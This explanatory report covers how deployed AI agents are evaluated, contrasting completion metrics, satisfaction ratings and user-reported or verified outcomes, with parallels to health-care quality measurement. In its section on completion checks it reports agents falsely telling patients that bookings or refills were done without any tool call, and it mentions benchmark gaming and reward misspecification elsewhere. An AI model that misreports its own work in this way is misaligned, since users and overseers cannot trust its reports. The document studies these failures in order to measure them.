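# Evaluating Deployed AI Agents: Task Completion Metrics and User-Reported Outcomes

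## Two ways to judge an agent, and what health care has tried

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions over several steps to carry out a request, such as issuing a refund or changing a program's code. Most agents today use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose each step and call the software tools that perform it. The field has no single agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its own products, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Under this definition, a shop's chatbot is an agent if it looks up an order and sends the refund, but not if it only explains the refund policy.

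An organisation that deploys an agent can judge it by checking whether it finished the task, or by asking the person who made the request whether they are better off. The results can differ. Health care has had the same problem for much longer. Governments and insurers have tied doctors' pay to measured performance, and health services have asked patients whether treatment helped.

### From the test bench to real users

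Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark first. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. A benchmark for a refund agent might contain a few hundred invented orders, each with the correct refund, and a second language model might play the customer.

There is no answer key for the work an agent does in deployment. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Nearly all of those agents served people, with 52% used mainly by a company's own employees and 40% by outside customers. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Coding agents are easier to check, because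 a computer can compile their work and run tests on it, but a team whose agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians learns of a mistake only when a payment falls through or a patient's approval comes late. The sample drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages are rough, but the reasons the teams gave probably apply more widely.

Real requests are also messier than test tasks. Anthropic sampled half a million completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, and half a million occasions when a person interrupted it. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. Among the interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections and 5% changed the requirements partway through. Claude classified the reasons, so these figures are also estimates. When requirements change, an evaluation based on an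 answer key written before the conversation would grade the agent on a request the user had since dropped.

The mix of requests also changes. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-week experiment on a coding agent that covers routine debugging, after which users start using the agent for code migrations. Analysts can reweight the results if debugging becomes less common, but reweighting can't recover the agent's effect on a type of task that the experiment didn't include.

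The agent and the people who grade it may also change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent and found that its performance shifted at times when the firm had recorded no new release, and that a changing mix of human reviewers had hidden a real improvement. In a survey of 27 firms with AI products, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63% had low confidence in whether model updates made their products better, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

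*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an agent passes every benchmark but its intended users abandon it. The benchmarks cannot detect this, and the monitoring software shows only that usage is falling, not why.

### Four measures of one refund

In an invented example, an online shop's support agent handles 10,000 customer conversations a month, and the shop's dashboard counts 7,000 of them as resolved. In one of those 7,000, a customer has returned a $60 coat but has not received her refund. The agent finds the order, confirms that the coat arrived, issues a refund to the card on file and tells her to expect it within five days. She thanks it, and the chat closes after six minutes.

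At that moment the shop updates its completion metric, the share of tasks that a rule, test or judge counts as finished or solved. The shop counts a chat as finished if the refund command went through and the customer did not ask for a human. Her chat passes, and the metric for the month stands at 70%. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes task completion as whether the agent achieves the predefined goals of a task, which researchers usually report as a success rate. The word "predefined" matters because somebody at the shop chose the rule before this customer wrote in.

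When prompted at the end of the chat, she gives the service five stars. This satisfaction rating is her opinion of the interaction, which was quick and polite. She cannot report the outcome yet, because the money has not had time to arrive.

The refund never arrives. The card on file had expired, so on the fourth day the bank sends the $60 back to the shop. A week after the chat, the shop asks her whether she has received the refund, and she says no. Her answer is a user-reported outcome, which is the user's own account of what happened to them as a result. Someone could also have checked the payment ledger, which shows the returned $60. A result established from records or an independent check, without relying on the agent's claim or the user's opinion, is a verified outcome.

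So the conversation passes on the completion metric and the satisfaction rating but fails on both measures of outcome, her report and the ledger. Those two measures can also disagree. If the money had arrived but she had looked at the wrong statement, she would have reported it missing even though the ledger showed the payment. Many requests also leave no record to check. If she had asked the agent to explain a confusing bill, only she could have said whether she now understood it.

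Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers could not ask users whether they got what they wanted, so they had a language model read each transcript and judge whether the person had succeeded. A stricter measure, "verified success", also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Where the user appeared to be a novice, 77% of sessions reached at least partial success and 15% reached verified success. For users rated intermediate or better, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. Switching definitions therefore changed the success rate by about 60 points, several times as much as the user's expertise did. Not all of that gap represents false successes, because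 the looser measure includes partial results and a real success can leave no evidence.

### Structure, process and outcome

Avedis Donabedian (1919–2000), a physician at the University of Michigan, had already given health care a vocabulary for sorting such measures. His *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* appeared in 1966, and the *Milbank Quarterly* reprinted it in 2005. Fifty years after it first appeared, it was still the most cited paper in that journal's history, according to the University of Michigan's *50 years ago this month, a new era in health care dawned*.

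Donabedian divided the assessment of care into three parts. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the hospital is run. Process is what practitioners do, such as whether they took a full history, ordered the right tests and operated competently. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

For the refund agent, structure would be the language model, the tools it may call, the limit on refunds and the human staff who take over hard cases. None of the four measures assesses structure. A buyer can inspect the agent's structure before its first conversation, though Donabedian cautioned that the link between structure and good process or results is often not well established.

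The completion metric is harder to classify as process or outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues call task completion "outcome-oriented", as agent researchers commonly do. Donabedian would mostly have disagreed. He saw care as an unbroken chain in which each intermediate end is also a means to something further. He called measurements of these intermediate steps "procedural end points" and classed them as process. Issuing a refund is one such step, since the shop does it so that the money will reach the customer. The later in the chain a completion check comes, the closer it is to measuring an outcome. If a customer asks only to change the email address on her account, the changed record is the whole result, so the completion check and the verified outcome are the same.

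User-reported and verified outcomes belong under outcome. Donabedian put satisfaction there too, among the outcomes that are difficult to measure. A later summary of his scheme in *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* also lists it as an outcome, next to changes in health status. That makes some sense in medicine, where patients come partly for reassurance. It works badly for the refund, where a five-star rating and a missing $60 would both count as outcomes, which is a good reason to report the rating separately.

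Donabedian thought that outcomes "remain the ultimate validators" of care, but advised against relying on them alone. Many things besides care affect outcomes, and some outcomes take decades to appear. A bad outcome also doesn't show where the fault lay. For example, a ledger can show that a refund failed, but someone has to read the agent's steps to find that it never checked the card's expiry date. Process measures have the opposite weakness, because care can follow accepted practice and still harm the patient. Donabedian gives the example of treating a congenitally dislocated hip by fixing the joint in a set position. Doctors considered this good medicine for white patients, but it could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

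He was also wary of records. In one hospital the pathologist had reported a particular abnormality in 60 to 65% of samples from the womb, and an outside investigator put the true figure at 5 to 8%. Verifying an outcome therefore requires a record that the party being judged did not write. To check a refund, for example, an evaluator would use the bank's ledger rather than the agent's closing note, "refund issued".

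### Paying for results and asking patients

Pay-for-performance schemes tie a provider's payment to its scores on chosen measures. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began a large one in 2004, when family doctors agreed to tie part of their income to 146 indicators covering ten chronic diseases, practice organisation and patients' experience. For example, a practice earned points for reviewing its asthma patients every 15 months, which is a process measure. Such measures dominate these schemes because outcomes like longer survival are hard to measure. In 2012, Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that mainly serves older people, began withholding 1% of its hospital payments and letting hospitals earn the money back, partly through patients' survey scores. Such schemes have had mixed results. A shop that paid its agent's vendor for each resolved conversation would be running a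 pay-for-performance scheme with a single indicator.

A patient-reported outcome measure, or PROM, is a tested questionnaire on which patients report their own symptoms or functioning. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) requires that the report come directly from the patient, with no interpretation by a clinician or anyone else, and advises using a PROM for matters that the patient knows best. A patient-experience survey asks instead how care was delivered. *Quality of Cancer Care in Switzerland* classes whether treatment reduced the pain as an outcome and whether somebody explained the treatment properly as an experience. Experience also differs from satisfaction. *Patient-centeredness* quotes an item from an American hospital survey that asks how often doctors treated the patient politely and with respect, from never to always. The answer reports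 events, whereas a satisfaction score is an overall verdict that depends heavily on what the patient expected. For the refund, the outcome question is whether the money is back, the experience question is whether the agent said when to expect it, and the satisfaction question is how many stars the user gives.

The rule against interpretation is directly relevant to agents. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) discourages proxy reports, in which another person answers as if they were the patient. When patients cannot answer for themselves, it recommends that an observer report only what they can observe. A language model that reads a transcript and decides whether the customer got what she needed is close to giving a proxy report, because the transcript shows that she typed "thanks" but not what happened in her bank account.

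England has used PROMs on a national scale. According to NHS England's *Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs)*, all providers of NHS-funded care have collected them since April 2009, and the programme now covers hip and knee replacements, with one questionnaire before the operation and one after. NHS England's *Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) in England, Final 2024/25 data* shows how far the wording of a question can move the answer:

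| Operation | Felt "much better" | Rated satisfaction "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | 85.8% | 49.1% |
| Knee replacement | 72.8% | 32.7% |

Many patients who chose a lower answer than "excellent" were presumably content, so the gap does not measure how many people healed but were unhappy. NHS England also urges caution with these data, partly because the response rate was low. It received about 30,000 post-surgery questionnaires for some 90,000 hip operations. Even so, a hospital that published only one of the two columns would give a very different impression depending on which it chose.

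### How far the comparison holds

Evaluating agents resembles evaluating medical care in three ways. First, the work is hard to observe. Donabedian noted that researchers could rarely get into doctors' private offices, and that a doctor who knows a colleague is watching may practise differently. A shop that buys an agent from a vendor often sees little more than the replies and a monthly count. Even the company behind the model may see only fragments. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to group the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session of work. Second, results arrive late, as with the insurance approvals. Third, the people served can judge only part of what they receive. A patient can tell whether the knee hurts less, but not whether the surgeon placed the implant well. Similarly, a customer knows whether the refund came, but not whether the agent exposed her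 card details along the way.

The comparison with health care is weakest in how a measure affects behavior once it is in place. A developer can train a model directly on the measure, running it through thousands of conversations and reinforcing whatever raised the score. A bonus influences a doctor far less, because the doctor still has years of medical training and a professional conscience. But of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 14 used off-the-shelf models, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, the method that rewards a model for high scores. For the other teams, a measure could still shape the agent, but more slowly, when staff rewrote its instructions or picked the better-scoring of two versions.

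Software also comes in identical copies. Doctors at one hospital make different mistakes, while a single faulty instruction affects all 10,000 of the shop's conversations at once. But copying also allows a comparison that no surgeon could make. Chou and colleagues describe "shadow" evaluation, in which a company runs its current model and a candidate on the same live requests and shows users only the current model's reply. This compares the two models' outputs but not their effects on users, because nobody receives the candidate's reply.

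Finally, an agent's operator can keep every message the agent sent and a record of every tool it called, whereas Donabedian found the records of office practice "disappointingly sketchy". This helps a lot with measuring process, but much less with measuring outcomes. Anthropic had the transcripts of its 400,000 coding sessions, but still could not tell whether people used the code or threw it away.

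## Deciding what counts as success and what the number will decide

The refund for the $60 coat counted as a success because someone at the shop had decided that an accepted refund command was enough. A shop that wants a better measure has to redefine success, in writing, before it collects data. It also has to decide what it will use the number for, because a rough count that helps engineers find faults may be a poor basis for paying a vendor.

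### From request to benefit

For a request to help the user, five things have to happen: the user asks, the agent acts, the agent does the job correctly, the user uses the result, and the user ends up better off. Any of these steps can fail, and each measure covers only some of them.

| Link | In the coat refund | What observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | She wants her $60 back | Her own report; the transcript shows only her wording |
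| Acted | The agent issues a refund | Completion metric |
| Done correctly | The refund goes to a card that can receive it | Verified outcome, or a completion metric with a strict check |
| Used | The money arrives and she can spend it | Verified outcome, or her own report |
| Better off | She has her money and no longer has to chase it | Her own report |

The satisfaction rating has no row because any of the five links might have influenced it.

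Developers' own checks usually stop around the third link. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for developers, defines "outcome" as the final state of the systems the agent worked on. When an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent requires a ticket marked resolved, a refund marked processed, an identity check, a confirmation message and a conversation of at most ten turns. These checks are much better than taking the agent's word for it, but the coat refund could have passed all of them, since the shop's system would have shown it as processed until the bank sent the money back.

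The first link can also break if the evaluator is wrong about what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result than the test allowed for. An airline might not call that a success. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the AI company Writer, defines goal completion by the goal that "task owners" set, which leaves open whether the owner is the shop or the customer. This makes no difference for the coat, but if a customer asks for a refund three months after the return window has closed, a polite refusal is correct for the shop and useless to her. The shop should probably count correct refusals separately so that they don't raise or lower the success rate.

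An early link is worth measuring only if it tends to lead to the later ones. Donabedian called this the "contributional validity" of a process measure, and it can be hard to establish. According to *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, doctors routinely scan the liver before colon cancer surgery because the scan affects their treatment decisions, yet no randomised trial has examined whether the scan helps patients. The shop can check its own measure more easily, by following a sample of issued refunds and counting how many arrive.

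### The case for completion metrics

The people who run the agent need to know quickly when something breaks. The shop's 10,000 conversations a month come to about 330 a day. If the completion rate is usually 70%, the daily figure would vary by chance, but would stay within about 5 points of that on 19 days out of 20. If a faulty new instruction pushed the rate down to 60%, the shop would probably notice the next morning. If the shop relied instead on a question sent a week later, and one customer in ten answered, it would have 33 answers about the bad day. Chance alone could move a figure based on so few answers by 16 points in either direction, so the shop would learn about the fault at least a week late and might miss it entirely.

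Medical researchers make a similar argument for measuring process. *Developing quality indicators for physician-staffed emergency medical services* recommends process indicators for emergency crews because these indicators work over short periods and with few patients, and detect small differences better than outcomes do. A long-term outcome also depends on every hospital unit that treated the patient after the crew left, much as whether a refund arrives depends partly on the bank. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* argues more generally that outcomes are most useful for judging a whole health system, and that process measures become relatively more useful as the focus narrows to a hospital or a single doctor.

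Completion metrics also cost little to run and can be audited. Anthropic describes checks written in code as fast, objective and reproducible, and developers can run them on every change to the agent, though such checks can reject good answers that the developers didn't foresee. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, points out that a log of the agent's steps ties each decision to the information its tools returned, so someone can later audit or replay the work. If the vendor and the shop disagree about a refund, they can check the log, but they can't replay a customer's survey answer in the same way.

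### The case for asking users

A user knows what she wants, but her agent may have been told only part of it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee found that their agent had bought a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The deal had closed and the goods had changed hands, so any completion metric would have counted it as a success. The agent had only an interview of less than ten minutes to work from, and the employee had no chance to intervene.

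Users also know how much effort a result took. The log of the coat refund shows a six-minute chat, but it wouldn't show an hour on hold the day before or an evening spent looking for the receipt. Users know whether the problem came back, too. A customer whose refund fails may phone the shop, write from another address or give up and shop elsewhere, and in each case the dashboard can still list the original chat as resolved.

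According to *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, outcomes seem to matter most to patients because they seek care to improve their health, while hospital managers learn more from structure and process.

People using a capable model can do much worse than the model does alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be involved and decided what to do. Some consulted a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the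 model. Participants who used a model listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out information the model needed, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. Later, participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model had offered. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now well behind the best, and newer ones may ask better questions. The experiment also doesn't show that asking the participants would have exposed the problem, since the researchers scored their answers against lists drawn up by doctors. But it does show that an evaluator who checks only the model's answers can miss most of the failures.

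### What evaluators measure now

Published research has concentrated on the early links. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, screened 138 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 and kept 84 that evaluated AI agents. Of those 84:

- 83% used technical measures, such as task success, accuracy or speed
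- 53% used measures of safety or governance
- 30% used human-centred measures, such as trust, ease of use or satisfaction
- 30% used economic measures, such as cost savings
- 15% used both technical and human-centred measures
- 5% followed an agent over time, which is about four papers

The 30% for human-centred measures is probably much higher than the share of papers that asked real people whether their problem was solved. A paper qualified if it included even one human-centred measure, and the reviewers accepted ratings from a language model in place of a user's. The two kinds of measure also differed in quality, with 72% of the technical ones referring to a formal benchmark but only 18% of the human-centred ones using a validated questionnaire.

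Jafari Meimandi and colleagues conclude that industry's productivity claims are premature. The counts support that if "premature" means unproven, but they can't show that the claims are false. The sample also consists only of publications, so it would miss any measurements that companies don't publish. Some of the failures the researchers describe involve older systems, including a self-diagnosis chatbot from a 2021 study, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

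Teams with agents in use involve people mainly to check the agent's work. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods had experts, operators or users check outputs for correctness, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. A person who approves an answer may not find out later whether it helped.

Anthropic's guide compares six evaluation methods and suggests when to use each. Automated tests are mainly for use before launch and after every change. Once the agent is live, monitoring can catch new kinds of request and unexpected failures. A/B tests suit significant changes if there is enough traffic. The guide recommends sorting through user feedback constantly, reading a sample of transcripts every week, and reserving formal studies with trained raters for subjective work and for calibrating automated judges. It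 lists "ground truth" on how agents perform as a strength of monitoring, and a lack of ground truth for grading as a weakness. Both are fair, because a log accurately records what the agent did but not whether that was right.

The guide uses "user feedback" to mean signals such as a thumbs-down or a bug report, which it describes as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. None of the six methods involves asking a random sample of users about the result some time after the task, which is a substantial gap for a shop that wants to know whether refunds arrive.

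### Four uses, and how much proof each needs

*Reporting standards for guideline-based performance measures* asks anyone who publishes a medical measure to state its intended use, such as internal improvement, public reporting or payment. The shop should do the same for its 70% figure. It could use the figure to learn where the agent fails, choose between agents, pay a vendor or train a model. An error in the figure generally does more damage the later the use comes in that list.

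A number used for learning needs the least proof, because if it points engineers to the wrong chats, they lose an afternoon. *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement* (Solberg, 1997) warns that measurement designed for research is usually too slow, expensive and elaborate for improving a single clinic's work. Even a bare count of rare events can help with learning. *Selecting Quality and Resource Use Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, recommends counting objects that surgeons leave inside patients, because every case deserves an investigation. It advises against using such counts to compare hospitals or pay them. The shop could treat refunds sent to the wrong person in the same way.

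To choose between two agents, the shop has to know that the difference in their scores is real. Adams, Mehrotra and Thomas (2010), in *Physician cost profiling reliability and risk misclassification*, examined the scores that insurers use to identify inexpensive doctors. They estimated each score's reliability, which is how much the differences between scores reflect real differences between doctors rather than chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was below 0.70, a common threshold, for 59% of the doctors. A scheme that labelled the cheapest quarter as "lower cost" would have misclassified 22% of doctors. Scores are often unreliable because each doctor has few eligible patients.

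Chance affects scores much less when an agent has 10,000 conversations a month, but the scores can still mislead if the check favours one agent. For example, the shop's rule fails any chat in which the customer asks for a human, so an agent that never mentions that option might score higher without solving more problems. An overall average can also mislead. *AlphaEval* tested commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies, and scores ranged from 62 out of 100 in technology research to 30 in human resources. The same model scored 64 in one company's product and 53 in another's, so a buyer needs results for the whole product on the kind of work it will do.

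A buyer with several measures may be tempted to blend them. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a weighted sum, and for high-stakes uses they suggest

U = 0.3T + 0.25H + 0.2R + 0.25C

where T, H, R and C are scores from 0 to 1 for technical performance, human factors, stability over time and fit with the setting. An agent with 0.9 for T but only 0.2 for H and R can reach at most 0.61, so the formula does expose a one-sided agent. But AHRQ warns that a composite of unrelated measures can hide the very difference that matters to someone making a choice. In the shop's case, courteous chats could make up for missing refunds. A minimum score on each measure would prevent that.

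To pay per resolution, the shop needs an accurate count as well as an accurate ranking of the agents. If a tenth of each agent's "resolved" customers still had their problem, the shop could still pick the better agent. But if it paid $1 for each of the 7,000 resolutions, it would spend $700 a month on failures. The vendor would also earn more by closing chats than by solving problems, so the shop needs a measure to counter that incentive. *Evaluation of Reliability and Correlations of Quality Measures in Cancer Care* argues that where a payment scheme in medicine already rewards efficiency, priority should go to measures of whether patients missed care they should have received. For the shop, that would mean looking for customers whose chats closed too early.

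Partial success should also be treated differently depending on whether the metric is used to set payment or to improve the agent. Anthropic recommends partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. This helps an engineer see which step failed, but the shop has no reason to pay for the attempt, since the customer still hasn't received the refund.

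A metric needs the most proof when it is used to train a model, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody thought to check for. Anthropic gives the example of a test that rewards an agent for searching the web when it should but never penalises unnecessary searches, which can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its guide also describes faulty tasks in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Someone can correct this scoring error in a one-off comparison, but a developer who trained on those tasks would have been teaching the model to ignore instructions.

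The order isn't strict. A five-year contract based on one comparison may deserve more evidence than a small monthly bonus.

### When to check records and when to ask

To decide which measure should count most, it helps to ask whether records or tests can establish the result and whether the user can see it.

| | User can see the result | User cannot reliably see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Records or tests can settle it | Refund: check every payment and ask a sample of customers | Code change that closes a security hole: run tests and have an expert review the code |
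| Records or tests cannot settle it | Negotiated purchase, whether the buyer wanted the item: ask the buyer | Medical advice, and whether a negotiated price was good: use expert review and controlled comparisons |

The refund is the easy case because the ledger covers every customer. Answers from a sample of customers add information the ledger lacks, such as how much effort the refund took.

For the code change, Anthropic uses the example of a flaw that lets someone log in with an empty password. The site's owner can see that the login page still works but not that the flaw is fixed, whereas a test can try an empty password and confirm that the site rejects it. Other code changes, such as repairing a broken button, belong in the first cell because the owner can check the repair by pressing the button.

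A person who receives medical advice may feel better or worse afterwards without knowing whether the advice was right. However, participants in the experiment reported in *But it sounded confident* (2026) often recognised inaccurate advice from a chatbot, though they could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Doctors can review a sample of conversations, and a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues can show whether people make better decisions with the agent than without it.

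The negotiated purchase appears in two cells because it has two results. The buyer can say at once whether they wanted a second snowboard, but can't tell whether another agent would have got a better price. Anthropic ran four parallel markets for the experiment and, in two of them, randomly assigned employees a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet employees rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 on average and the weaker model's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The record of a single sale contains only the agreed price, so Anthropic could see the difference only by running the same market more than once with different models.

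## Building a completion check and measuring its errors

A completion check is the rule a completion metric uses to decide which conversations count as completed, such as the one that passes 7,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations. Any such rule will pass some conversations that left the problem unsolved and fail some that solved it. The shop can't eliminate these errors, but it can estimate how common they are by investigating a few hundred conversations.

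### Claims, commands and records

The easiest check is to trust the agent's own report that it has finished. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon found that this is much riskier with some models than with others. They had ten language models help patients of an imaginary primary-care clinic. Each model had 15 tools for tasks like booking appointments and requesting refills, and handled the same 1,200 scenarios, with another language model playing the patient. One of the weakest models, Qwen3-Next-80B, often told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it hadn't called any tool. The four strongest never claimed to have finished a task without making the matching tool call. General ability doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-120B also scored near the bottom but rarely made false claims of completion.

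Comparing the agent's claims with its log of tool calls reveals invented bookings, but a real booking can still be wrong. Some of the Claude-based agents told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3. Other agents accepted the nearest free slot the tool returned without checking it against the time the patient requested. To catch these errors, a check has to compare the details of the tool call with both the patient's request and what the agent told the patient.

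Many agents end a task by issuing a command, such as FINISH, that tells the surrounding software to stop. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents issued this command separately from how often they were right. The agents attempted 300 tasks, such as looking up a patient's data or ordering medication, in a simulated hospital records system. A task counted as completed if the agent issued FINISH within the allowed number of turns and without a fatal error. It counted as successful only if the final answer also matched the reference answer. The best agent completed every task but succeeded at 71.33% of them.

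Completion and success can move in opposite directions. When the researchers gave three models A-Mem, an existing method for storing and retrieving past attempts, average completion rose from 79.89% to 92.11% while average success fell from 41.22% to 30.44%. A dashboard that counted FINISH commands would have shown an improvement, even though the share of tasks finished with a wrong answer (completion minus success) rose from 39% to 62%.

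In a hospital, a finished but incorrect answer is probably not a more benign failure than a crash, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. Staff will notice a crash but may not notice a wrong medication order that the agent has reported as finished. The models in their study were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the best current agents perform.

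A check can also compare the final state of the database with the expected state. This would catch both the invented booking and the wrong date, but it can pass an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which a do-nothing agent passed 38% of airline booking tasks. An agent can pass this way when the correct response is to refuse the request, because the untouched database already matches the expected one. The shop would have the same problem with refund requests that arrive too late, since the ledger looks the same whether the agent explained the policy or ignored the customer. The result also depends on when the check runs. The refund for the $60 coat would have passed on the third day and failed on the fourth.

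Software tests, which run the agent's code and compare the result with what a developer expected, are reliable for the behaviour they cover. If the shop had a coding agent repair its refund page, a test could send a refund to a valid card and confirm that it went through. It would cover expired cards only if a developer had thought to include them. Tests can also reject correct work. A test that looks for the words "your refund is on its way" would fail an agent that wrote "we have refunded your card".

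### Using a language model as the grader

A language model can recognise that those two sentences mean the same thing, and it can grade a whole conversation against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The usual way to test such a grader is to measure its agreement with people, but raw agreement can be misleading. If two raters each passed 90% of chats at random, they would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

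κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of cases on which the raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The random raters would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Caban cites a preprint in which a check that searched for expected text scored 0.049 against human raters, so it did hardly better than chance. A panel of three language models scored 0.432 and a single model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.567, while two humans scored 0.835 against each other. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current one would probably do better, but the shop would have to measure that for itself. Evaluators often skip this step. Of 55 papers that Caban examined, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, though Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate such failures, so the share in the whole literature may be lower.

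Vatanparvar and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as graders. Each received the patient's record, the conversation and the log of tool calls, and scored the agent from 1 to 5 in six areas using 102 criteria. These scores revealed problems that a completion check would miss. All ten models passed at least 93% of conversations on task completion, but pass rates ranged from 32% to 88% on triage, which included asking enough about symptoms to judge how urgently the patient needed care.

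Eight clinicians also scored a sample of 75 conversations without seeing the graders' scores. The graders came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of conversations, depending on the area. The clinicians came within one point of each other in 63% to 93%. However, the pass mark was 3, so two scores one point apart can mean a pass and a fail. The graders were stricter than the clinicians on safety, by almost a full point on average, but slightly more lenient on task completion, by 0.22 points. Leniency on task completion would cost a shop money if it paid for each resolved chat. The researchers also refined the rubrics after studying where graders and clinicians disagreed, so agreement on new conversations might be lower.

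Caban's survey gives some idea of which questions a language model can answer reliably. Three models and Caban independently classified the 55 papers. They agreed closely on which agreement statistic each paper had used, since this is printed in the paper. They scored 0.834 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much less, at 0.536, on whether the statistic suited the study, which requires judgement. The models also had to quote the sentence supporting each answer, and 8–10% of the quotations did not exist in the paper.

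A model that grades support chats will probably have a similar pattern of errors. The transcript shows whether the customer asked for a human, but the grader has to infer whether her problem was solved. The shop can reduce the risk of error by giving the grader the payment ledger as well as the transcript, requiring a quotation for each verdict, and using software to check that the quotation is real.

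### What vendors bill as a resolution

Companies that sell support agents often count a conversation as solved when the customer stops replying. This is called an assumed resolution. The measure is easy to record, but it includes customers who gave up as well as those who got their refunds.

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per resolution and distinguishes confirmed resolutions from assumed ones. A customer confirms a resolution by replying with something like "Ok thanks". Otherwise, Fin assumes a resolution if the customer doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours of the agent's last answer. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation to decide whether the agent resolved the request. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists the company's Help Agent at $2 per resolution. Martin's *Complete Guide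 to Agentforce Pricing Options*, drawing on an interview with the product's head, Prasad Raje, reports that Salesforce counts a session as resolved if it meets three conditions: the customer and agent exchanged at least two turns of messages, the customer's final feedback was not explicitly negative, and either the customer did not escalate to a human or the final feedback was explicitly positive.

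| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | $1.50 to $2.00, according to outside reports | $2.00 |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 hours by message, 10 minutes by voice |
| Silent customer | Counts as resolved if the agent gave an answer | Counts as verified if a language model agrees | Counts as resolved after at least two turns |
| Customer asks for a human | No charge in most cases | No charge | No charge unless final feedback is positive |

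Futurum Group's *Will Zendesk’s Resolutions-Driven Strategy Resonate With Customers?* gave a starting price of $1.50 for Zendesk in 2025. My AskAI's *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained*, a blog post by another vendor, adds a pay-as-you-go price of $2.00.

All three companies would probably bill for the coat refund. The customer thanked the agent, which Fin counts as confirmation, and gave five stars, which Salesforce counts as positive feedback. The transcript given to Zendesk's model would show that the agent issued the refund and the customer was pleased. Zendesk's 72-hour window would also have ended before the bank returned the money on the fourth day. Fin would cancel the charge if the customer came back to the same conversation for help, but its published rule doesn't mention customers who phone or open a new chat.

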